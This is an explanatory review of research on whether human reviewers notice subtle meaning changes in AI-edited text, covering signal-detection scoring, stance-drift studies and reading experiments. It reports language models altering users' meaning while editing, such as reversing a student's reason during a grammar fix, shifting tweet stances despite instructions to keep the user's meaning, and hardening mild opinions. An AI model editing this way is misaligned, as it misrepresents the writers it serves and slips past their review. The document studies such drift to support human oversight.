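# How well human reviewers notice subtle meaning changes in AI-edited text

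## What a subtle meaning change is and how noticing it is measured

People often write a text, ask an AI system to polish it, and then review the result before sending it, to decide whether it still conveys what they meant. These systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of writing, and they can alter a claim or drop a qualification while correcting punctuation. To measure how often reviewers notice, researchers need a definition of a change in meaning and a way of scoring the reviewer.

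In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave students' essays about self-driving cars to several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku. One of the instructions was to revise the essay for grammar. A student had written that America was perhaps not ready for such cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also removed the word "perhaps" and added new material, including a remark that tension over the cars would last until production costs came down.

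The model's main error was to replace "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", which are fair and slightly more formal synonyms, but put each where the other had been. The grammar is correct throughout, but the reason now favours self-driving cars while the conclusion still opposes them. Abdulhai and colleagues ran the grammar instruction both with and without an expert's comments on the draft, and they do not specify which run produced this edit. An expert's comment might explain the added material, but probably not the swap.

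### Meaning and style

A meaning change is an edit that would lead a careful reader to attribute a different claim, position, tone or degree of certainty to the writer. The self-driving sentence mixes several of these changes, so invented pairs help to separate them.

Position, or stance, is whether a writer is for, against or neutral towards a proposition, and how strongly. Suppose an editor changes "The trial does not justify extending the scheme" to "The trial does not rule out extending the scheme." The writer opposed the extension but now seems open to it. In the student's essay, the edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would find nothing wrong.

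Certainty usually depends on hedges, which are words and phrases such as "may", "perhaps" and "in most cases" that limit a writer's commitment to a claim. The student's "perhaps" was a hedge. Changing "The new rota may have reduced absences" to "The new rota reduced absences" removes the hedge and presents a guess as a finding.

An edit can change a sentence's tone without changing the facts. "The minister still hasn't bothered to publish the figures" and "The minister has not yet published the figures" describe the same delay, but the second leaves out the reproach.

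A style edit changes none of this. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), an experiment in which participants reworked AI-written drafts to sound more like themselves, some edits changed only the style, such as "assistance" to "help". Others changed a fact, such as "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The two kinds of edit look much alike on a screen. Participants reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the documents, so even people who set out to fix the style sometimes change facts too.

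Researchers have distinguished surface edits from meaning-changing ones since at least 1981, according to Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on why people revise texts. However, they disagree about which edits change meaning. In the simplified scheme that Lan and colleagues describe as common, cutting redundancy or complexity counts as changing meaning. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, classify edits that make a text more concise as preserving meaning, along with changes to tone, which they treat as part of style. Their scheme suits a study of how revision improves writing, which was their purpose, but it suits a reviewer less well, because someone who signed an angry letter would not accept that only the style had changed if a polite one was sent instead.

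Even with fixed categories, people disagree about individual edits. Du and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 4,018 edits to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, sorting the edits into six categories. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Screened crowd workers reached 0.36. The figure rose to 0.50, which is moderate, after trained linguists relabelled the edits that had no majority label. Much of the disagreement was between similar kinds of harmless edit, such as clarity and coherence, so agreement on whether the meaning changed may well be higher. Still, counting the meaning changes a reviewer missed requires a list of them, and that list is partly a matter of judgment. Experimenters can make the list much more reliable by planting the changes themselves, for example by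 deleting a "may" or reversing a comparison, though planted changes may not resemble the ones that AI systems make.

### What the reviewer has to go on

How hard the job is depends on what the reviewer can compare the edited text with. There are four common situations.

Writers often compare an edited text with the original only from memory. They paste a draft into a chatbot, get a clean version back and read that. By then they probably remember mostly the gist of the draft, its general sense rather than its exact wording, and a word like "perhaps" adds little to the gist.

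In another arrangement, the reviewer sees the two versions side by side. They have all the information but have to find the differences themselves, and nearly every line will differ if a model has rewritten the text freely.

Software can also mark every insertion and deletion, as "track changes" does, so that reviewers only have to judge the edits, not find them. However, classical comparison programs match strings of characters, and Lan and colleagues note that such surface-level methods lump together edits that differ in meaning and fail to capture moved text or paraphrase. Such a display would show the self-driving edit as "perks" replaced by "drawbacks" and "cons" replaced by "benefits", in the same colours as any other word change.

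Finally, the reviewer may never have seen the original, like a manager who approves a report that a colleague has already run through an AI system. An attentive reviewer could still catch changes that are evident from the edited text alone, such as the contradiction in the self-driving sentence. But they could not notice the missing "perhaps", because the sentence it was cut from reads well without it.

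Professional translators have separate names for some of these tasks. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023) defines "revision" as examining a whole translation against its source, "review" as examining the translation alone, and a "check" as the translator's own examination of the finished work. In ordinary speech, people call approving an AI edit "review" whether or not anyone looks at the original.

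It also matters whether the reviewer wrote the original. An author knows what the text was supposed to convey, including things the draft expressed badly, and can reject an edit that would seem faithful to a third party, who has only the words to go on. Unlike ISO's translator, though, an author reviewing an AI edit did not write the version being checked.

Noticing a change is also different from acting on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists three preconditions for monitoring AI output: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Intervening has separate conditions, including authority, skill and willingness. A reviewer who doesn't have the original text fails the first precondition for monitoring, however careful they are. A reviewer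 who has the changes marked may notice that "perhaps" was deleted but misinterpret the deletion as a stylistic edit.

These steps can also occur separately in data. A reviewer may notice that an edit has strengthened a claim, like the stronger version and report nothing, which a researcher who counts reports will score as a miss. Another may repair a sentence without flagging it. A repair can also do harm. Someone who spots the contradiction in the self-driving sentence but has no original to consult might resolve it by changing the conclusion to "America is ready". The text would then be coherent but argue the opposite of what the student believed.

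### Scoring the reviewer

The hit rate is the share of real meaning changes that the reviewer notices, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer misses. A false alarm is a harmless edit or unchanged passage that the reviewer reports as a meaning change. The hit rate is a poor measure of skill without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to combine the two. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people watching for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each edit arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Real meaning changes arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless rewordings look more suspicious than some real changes. The reviewer reports an edit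 when suspicion passes some threshold.

Two separate things therefore determine the results. One is sensitivity, the distance between the average suspicion that real changes arouse and the average that harmless edits arouse. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell meaning changes from harmless edits. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31% correspond to a d′ of 2.

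The other is the threshold for reporting a change, measured by c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. A positive c means the reviewer is cautious and reports a change only when fairly sure, while a negative c means the reviewer reports changes readily.

In an invented example, an AI system makes 40 edits to a document, and 4 of them change its meaning. The reviewer has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5, which means the reviewer leans towards not flagging edits. On average, this reviewer misses 1.6 of the 4 meaning changes (4 × 0.4) and raises 3.6 false alarms (36 × 0.1). If each detection is independent of the others, the chance of catching all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

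Simple accuracy would not show most of this. On average, the reviewer judges 34.8 of the 40 edits (87%) correctly. A person who approved the whole document without reading it would get 36 (90%) right.

Now give the same reviewer a lower threshold and leave sensitivity where it was.

| Invented example: 40 edits, 4 of them meaning changes | Cautious threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
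| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected misses | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected false alarms | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Chance of catching all four, if independent | 13% | 66% |

The reviewer in the right-hand column is no better at telling the two kinds of edit apart. The extra catches come with about eleven more false alarms, which may well be acceptable for a contract, though few people would put up with them for a routine email. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a compromise in which radiologists examine every image with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

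The distinction also affects how to help a reviewer who misses changes. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in their threshold, and the remedies for that would fail if they were losing sensitivity. Similarly, telling reviewers to be more suspicious of AI edits might only change their threshold, moving them from the left column of the table to the right. Giving them the original or marking the changes might raise d′.

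The 13% figure assumes that the four changes are equally hard to spot and that catching one is independent of catching the others. Neither is likely. If the hit rates were 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would still be 0.6, but the chance of catching all four would drop to about 4%, mainly because the hardest change is so rarely caught. Variation in a reviewer's attention has the opposite effect and raises that chance. If a reviewer either reads the whole document closely or skims all of it, hits and misses cluster together. In the extreme case, the reviewer catches all four changes 60% of the time and none of them the other 40%.

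Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of edit. Equal spread is doubtful here because "meaning change" covers everything from a reversed argument to one lost adverb. Also, z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who catches four out of four until the researcher adjusts the score or adds more edits.

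The calculation is rough, and it requires a test that includes harmless edits as well as harmful ones. When researchers publish only a hit rate, a low figure could mean that people did not see the changes or that they saw them but did not think them worth reporting.

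## How often AI editing changes meaning

The invented document in the previous section had four meaning changes among 40 edits. Researchers have not yet produced a comparable count for real AI edits. Most have measured how far an edit moves a text, or in which direction, without asking people to mark individual changes. Their results still show what kinds of changes a reviewer should expect, and that the number of changes depends heavily on what the AI was asked to do.

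### Student essays and their AI revisions

The self-driving-car essay came from a set of 86 that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each AI revision with the student's own. They made five kinds of request: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar revision, an expansion, and a completion of the essay from its first paragraph.

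The models replaced far more words than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word in the same proportions and rises as those proportions diverge. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude, the model that distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48 on general revisions. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and added 57–90% more adjectives, while students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Essays that lose half their pronouns sound much less like a person talking about their own experience, so many of these edits probably changed the tone.

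Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently altered a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is harder to say how often the models changed a claim. In one example, a student set out four objections to self-driving cars, granted that "both sides make valid points" and concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's revision also favoured them, but more confidently than the student had, and it replaced the four objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation.

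Abdulhai and colleagues also report large shifts in meaning from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for those edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The models were therefore following instructions when they rewrote the essays, not ignoring a request to leave the text alone. The grammar request changed the meaning much less. On a measure of distance in meaning, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.240 for the "minimal" edit and 0.051 for the grammar edit, and Gemini's was 0.347 and 0.039.

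Those figures come from runs without the expert's comments. On a second version of the measure, adding the comments to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift for both models. The models were probably acting on the comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Someone who asks for grammar corrections and supplies nothing else can therefore expect fewer changes to check, although a model did reverse the student's reason for opposing self-driving cars in response to a grammar request.

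### What distance between embeddings can establish

The measure of distance relies on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get similar vectors. Researchers usually compare two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Abdulhai and colleagues compressed the vectors into two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were mostly parallel and led to a region that contained no student essays. They were also longer than the students' arrows, except for light edits. The models' edits clearly have something in common, but the arrows do not show whether it is an opinion,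 a formal style or both.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to argue that AI edits retain a text's core content. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished thousands of human texts, including Reddit stories and computer science abstracts, and 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. The style became more uniform, with the variance in writing complexity falling by a reported 21–50%.

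Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, and average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models had changed form and not content.

Van Nuenen used MiniLM, the same embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues used to argue that AI editing alters meaning. Their results don't conflict, because Van Nuenen compared AI rewrites with unrelated texts, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared them with the writers' own revisions. An AI rewrite can be much closer to the original than an unrelated text is, but still further from it than the writer's own revision.

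Neither comparison can establish whether a claim changed, because embeddings are poor at registering small words that affect meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences produced 0.98, so a contradiction scored as closer than a slight change of emphasis. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this weakness to similarity scores that mainly reflect topic and leave out negation. An edit can therefore reverse an argument and still score above 0.95. A low score doesn't establish that a claim changed either, since adding a paragraph of accurate detail would also lower it.

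Van Nuenen's own results suggest that the rewrites may have changed more than form. They contained fewer causal words such as "because" and more hindsight phrases such as "looking back". Removing a "because" can remove a reason the writer gave. In one story, the narrator had messaged a stranger out of worry, explaining "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy". Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, changed this love into a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, which is a different claim about the narrator. Across all the stories, the instruction to preserve voice and emotional tone reduced the average stylistic change by 32%, compared with a request to improve the story while preserving its meaning.

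Sourati and colleagues also found that classifiers that predict a writer's party from the text mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often after a rewrite. A rewrite could have this effect without changing any claim, but it probably changed the tone.

### Posts on contested topics

Stance classifiers measure meaning more closely than embedding distance does, because they score whether a text is for or against a particular thing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues used them on posts about 13 contested topics in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). In the task closest to editing, nine models reworked human-written tweets on six of the topics. The researchers told the models to improve the post, make it more engaging or polish it, while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar rewriting feature for more than two years.

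The classifiers gave each post a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Nearly every model shifted posts in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, made tweets more favourable on five topics and less favourable on the sixth, atheism. The five included feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A political lean would not easily explain why tweets became more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. Part of the reason may be that polished posts sound more enthusiastic about their subject.

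Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites from their main analysis if the classifiers placed them on the opposite side from the original, because they thought users would be unlikely to share them. They counted these reversals separately. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed sides for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model they tested.

| Topic of tweet | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
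|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One tweet called summer ice cracking "SO ALARMING" and carried the tag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, turned it into a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction". An author who reads that before posting should notice the change, but smaller shifts are harder to catch. Another tweet asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails, with a tag saying the writer was still voting for her. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept the request but added "Can't wait to vote for you", which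 turned grudging loyalty into eagerness and raised the score from 0.72 to 0.98.

The classifiers labelled about 87% of the human tweets correctly, and 82% of those about feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, but the classifiers could still mislabel the rewrites. Random errors would affect both sides about equally, so they can't explain why Gemma reversed 61% of the tweets against feminism and under 1% of those in favour. A systematic error could explain some of the difference, for instance if the classifiers tended to label cheerful prose as supportive.

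As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to Gemma's instructions. As expected, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but they also respond to other things. For example, the larger Gemma model restated the tweet "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" at greater length and added some gratitude, and the score for atheism fell from 0.17 to 0.05. The tweet never mentioned atheism, and the edit does not seem to have changed the author's view of it.

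Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what would happen if many people on a social network used the same editor. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages their initial opinion with the opinions they see others express:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. If an AI system shifts posts before others read them, the shift enters the average at every round. In the simplest version, the system pulls each opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off shift multiplied by

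(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, for example, the multiplier is about 2.9. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using shifts estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users adopted the editor, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

That figure is the largest from a range of assumed conditions, and nobody has observed such an effect on a real platform. The simulation also assumes that adopters publish every edit unchanged, so their hit rate for noticing meaning changes is zero. Users who noticed and reversed some of the shifts would reduce the effect, but the simulation does not estimate how many would.

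### Mild opinions and strong ones

A score that records only "for" or "against" can miss a change from "I agree" to "I strongly agree". In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured such changes on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and an assigned stance, and asked it to write an argument of up to 100 words, so the experiment did not involve editing. In a second call, they gave the same model only the proposition and the argument, and asked it to choose the stance that the argument expressed. They did this 100 times for every stance on 112 propositions, with nine models. The setup resembles someone having a chatbot write an email that gives their opinion, and a colleague asking another chatbot what the email says.

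The stance preservation rate is the share of cases in which the second stance matches the first, weighting each starting stance equally. Random guessing would score 0.2, and a perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.686. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593 in its default configuration.

The average combines very different results for strong and mild opinions. GPT-5.4 preserved strong agreement 99.6% of the time and strong disagreement 98.2%, but mild agreement only 14.7% and mild disagreement only 13.6%. It preserved neutral positions 70.3% of the time. Based on Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the errors, GPT-5.4 turned about 82% of mild opinions into strong opinions on the same side. It reversed the stance in fewer than 2% of all cases, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model.

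Mild positions are easier to lose on any such scale because they can shift in either direction, but that can't fully explain the result, since all nine models turned mild opinions into strong ones more often than the reverse. Liu and colleagues did not isolate a cause. One plausible cause is that a request to argue for a position encourages a one-sided case. Mild and strong support often differ only in hedges and concessions, and a short argument has little room for them.

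Most of the remedies they tried had little effect. With GPT-4o mini, which started at 0.570, they shuffled the answer options, supplied worked examples, had the model name the stance in words before choosing it, and asked it to check its own work. None of these raised the rate above 0.589. GPT-5.4 reached 0.637 when told to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and 0.775 when it also reasoned more. However, the added reasoning reduced the share of neutral positions that survived from 72% to 61%.

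Human reviewers can catch an error the first model made in the text, but not one the second model made in reading it. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned stance was mild agreement, the majority of readers judged all 20 arguments to express disagreement, so the error was in the text. When the assigned stance was mild disagreement, the majority did not judge the arguments to express strong disagreement, but the second model consistently classified them that way. Some of the drift in the overall rate may therefore come from the second model's misreading, which makes the rate a poor estimate of how many errors a person checking a draft would face.

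Individual readers agreed with the majority 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. The study is very small, and it used a proposition on which GPT-5.4 was already known to reverse stances. Still, it is the only one of these studies to have people judge the stance of AI-written texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues name work with human readers as a next step, as does van Nuenen. People comparing an original with its edit could record a lost "perhaps" or a reversed reason on any topic, which a stance classifier can't do. They would also disagree fairly often, as Du and colleagues' annotators did, so several people would need to judge each edit.

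### When the model writes more of the text

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate a large share of the essay.

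The share of essays that took no side, as judged by GPT-4o, was 69% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI. Writers who notice a change of voice may therefore not undo it.

The neutral essays are weaker evidence of changed opinions than they may seem. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the ones who let it write the essay. Participants also did not write a draft first, so there is no original to compare with the final essay.

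The result also appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models made mild opinions stronger and often turned neutral positions into opinions. The instructions may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues told the model which stance to take, while a participant who only asked for an essay on the question may well have got a balanced one.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied writing with higher stakes, the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. A detection program had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to name clarity as a strength, and AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Scores were also higher in the AI-generated reviews,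 averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 in the human reviews, on a scale from 0 to 10. This difference of 0.3 points contradicts the abstract's description of the scores as "a full point higher".

These differences could affect which papers a conference accepts, but they don't show that AI changed anyone's meaning. Nobody knows what the reviewers who used AI would have written without it, and some may have read the generated review and fully agreed with it.

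### Newer models

Many of the models in these studies were small or already old. The most capable ones that rewrote people's texts were GPT-5.6 Luna and the three that van Nuenen tested in March 2026. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

The results so far do not show steady improvement in newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the stance of fewer tweets than most of the other models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested. But when it turned single-sentence arguments against gun control into posts, 21% of the posts supported gun control, compared with 15% for the older Qwen3 32B. GPT-5.4 made the smallest stylistic changes of the three models van Nuenen tested. In Liu and colleagues' test, it preserved stances less well than GPT-4.1 by default, but better when it was told to check its work and given more reasoning effort.

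## Laboratory studies of reading and proofreading

The measurements of AI edits involved very few human readers. Psychologists, however, have spent decades making small changes to short texts and recording whether readers notice. None of the experiments in this section used AI edits, but the experimenters wrote the changes, so they knew exactly what readers should find. The results help explain how a competent reader can look straight at a changed word and miss it.

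### Memory for wording and for meaning

People forget exact wording quickly. In an experiment from the 1960s, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard one test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or slightly changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as making an active sentence passive. The test came either straight after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage.

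People tested immediately recognised all kinds of change well. After 80 syllables, or roughly 50 to 60 English words, they recognised changes of form little better than chance, but still recognised changes of meaning well. Listeners seem to remember the wording until they understand the sentence, and after that they remember the meaning.

Later research found that fluency may even weaken memory for wording. *Nonnative readers are more sensitive to changes in surface linguistic information* compared how well native and second-language readers of German remembered which of two synonyms a text had used, and whether a sentence was active or passive. The native readers were less sensitive to changes in either.

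This is mostly good news for writers who check an AI edit against their memory of the draft. They may forget whether they wrote "help" or "assistance", which rarely matters, but they should remember what they were claiming. However, they can only notice a change of meaning if they remember the original meaning precisely enough to tell the versions apart. Someone who remembers only that the new rota was linked to fewer absences can't tell whether the draft said it "reduced" them or "may have reduced" them.

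### Reading that is good enough

People often store less detail than they think. When asked "How many animals of each sort did Moses put on the ark?", most people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Price (2008), in *The Use of Focus Cues in Healthy Ageing*, describes Erickson and Mattson's 1981 demonstration of it. Participants read the question aloud before answering, so they couldn't have skipped the name, and Erickson and Mattson checked afterwards that they knew the story. The illusion seems to depend on similarity. Moses and Noah are both biblical figures, and Erickson and Mattson thought that people would notice a less similar name.

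One explanation is the "good-enough" account of Ferreira and colleagues, in which readers represent a text in only as much detail as the situation requires. The answer to the question about the ark is a number, which a reader can give after registering only "that man in the Bible with the animals."

If this account is right, readers should catch more errors when the sentence draws attention to the incorrect word, and they do. Linguists call the emphasized part of a sentence its focus, and it usually answers a question the reader might have in mind. As Price recounts, Brédart and Modolo found that people fell for the illusion less often when the sentence began "It was Moses who". Bohan and colleagues had people read about a restaurant manager who told a customer that an empty table would soon be "vacated". People noticed the error 77% of the time when the sentence put the table in focus and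 65% when it did not.

Baker and Wagner asked people to judge whether statements were true. People were less likely to spot false information, such as the Emerald City being named after a "precious red stone", when it was in a subordinate clause than when it was the main point of the sentence. An AI edit that puts a new claim in a subordinate clause would therefore probably be harder to catch than one that gives the claim its own sentence, even for a reader who knows the claim is false.

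### One changed word

The Moses illusion shows that people miss errors, but a reviewer who has the original faces a different task: noticing that two versions differ. Psychologists first studied this task with pictures. Austen and Enns (2000), in *Change Detection: Paying Attention To Detail*, note that people sometimes miss a change made during a brief interruption even when attending to the object that changes. Thornton and Fernandez Duque (2000) add that people may register some changes without being aware of them, which tests that rely on explicit reports would not detect.

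Sturt, Sanford and colleagues adapted the method to text in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004). People read a short passage, saw a blank screen, read the passage again, and reported any word that had changed. In one experiment, the passage was about a night at the pub, and the word "cider" might change to "beer" or something less closely related. The passage focused on the cider half the time ("What Jamie really liked was the cider") and on Jamie the other half ("It was Jamie who really liked the cider").

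A second experiment varied the sentence before the critical one instead. The critical sentence was "In fact, the man with the hat was arrested", and "hat" could change to "cap" or "dog". If the earlier sentence said that everybody was wondering which man got into trouble, the hat mattered because it identified him. If it said that everybody was wondering what was going on that night, the hat was an incidental detail.

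In both experiments, people usually caught a change to an unrelated word, such as "hat" to "dog", whether or not the original word was in focus, but they caught a change from "hat" to "cap" more often when the hat was in focus.

Sturt and colleagues explain this by how specifically a reader represents a word. A reader might store "hat" as a particular kind of hat or just as something worn on the head. A reader who has stored only the latter won't notice a change to "cap", because it fits just as well, but "dog" fits neither representation. On this account, focus makes the representation more specific. The account also extends to changes in a text's position or certainty. If a reader stores "The trial does not justify extending the scheme" as "the trial was lukewarm about the scheme", then "The trial does not rule out extending the scheme" might fit well enough.

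Researchers at the University of Glasgow later ran a similar test on 32 students while tracking their eye movements. Each student read 56 short passages twice, with half a second between readings, and said whether a word had changed. Half the passages contained a change. In one, the seat "by the exit" became the seat "by the door". The students knew their task was to find changes, but the researchers asked them to read each version only once, at their normal pace.

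| Was the critical word in focus? | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78% | 16% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| No | 66% | 21% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The researchers published accuracy rates, and d′ and c are calculated from the averages. Focus made the students better at telling changed passages from unchanged ones, not just readier to report a change, since c was nearly the same with and without focus. When the word was out of focus, they missed about a third of the changes, even though they were looking for them and the passages were only three sentences long.

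Eye tracking showed that, on the first reading, the students spent about as much time on the critical word whether or not it was in focus. Longer looking therefore can't explain why they remembered focused words in more detail. The more detailed memory does not seem to require visible extra effort, so the time a reviewer spends on a sentence may be a poor guide to how much of it they have taken in.

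On the second reading, when students wrongly answered "no change", they spent 24–30% longer on the changed word and the words just before it than they spent on the same words in unchanged passages when that answer was right. Only 19 students had enough data for this comparison. The researchers took the result to mean that people can register a change without becoming aware of it. Some students may instead have had a faint suspicion that they judged too weak to report, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish between these explanations. If suspicion explains part of the effect, some reviewers who approve a changed sentence may have hesitated over it first.

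Emphasising one part of a sentence may also leave readers with a poorer memory of its other details. Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009), in *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences*, compared sentences that emphasised one phrase ("It was John who lost his daughter") with neutral ones ("John lost his daughter"). After the sentence emphasising John, people read a follow-up sentence about him about a quarter of a second faster than after the neutral version, and one about the daughter about a quarter of a second slower. In a second experiment, people listened for changed words, and they remembered the emphasised phrase better and the other phrase worse than in neutral sentences.

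Emphasis can come from typography or voice as well as grammar. In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, Sanford, Sanford, Molle and colleagues (2006) found that people noticed more changes to a word when it was in italics or when a speaker stressed it.

Readers can also easily miss changes in word order. Pegado and Grainger (2020), in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading*, showed people a scrambled string of five French words for 0.3 seconds, then a second string after a one-second gap. Some of the strings were made of nonsense words. People missed 44% of the changes when two neighbouring items had swapped places, but only 23% when two new items had replaced them. The experiment is only weakly comparable to the student essay in which Claude Haiku swapped "perks" and "cons", because people saw the scrambled strings so briefly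 and were also reading digits aloud to keep them from rehearsing the words.

Not every study finds that readers miss much. In *Change detection*, Kennette, Wurm and Van Havermaet (2010) gave people pairs of sentences in which the subject might change from "flower" to the broader "plant", the narrower "rose" or the unrelated "prince". People who read both sentences in English caught nearly all of the changes in every condition, whether or not the changed word was in focus. English speakers who also knew French read the first sentence in English and the second in French. They did better when the word was in focus and when the new word was unrelated. This result is much closer to what Sturt and colleagues found.

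The most likely reason for the difference is that the English task was easy. A reader who has just seen one sentence, and knows that its subject may change, can probably remember the exact word. When the second version is in French, every word is different, so the reader can compare only the meanings. An AI rewrite is somewhere between the two. It is in the same language as the draft, but if most of the words have changed, matching them is little help. The French condition may therefore be the better guide to how people review heavy rewrites, although translation adds other difficulties.

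### Small words and hedges

Most of these experiments changed nouns, such as "cider" or "hat". Hedges are often much shorter, and there is some evidence that readers pay less attention to short words.

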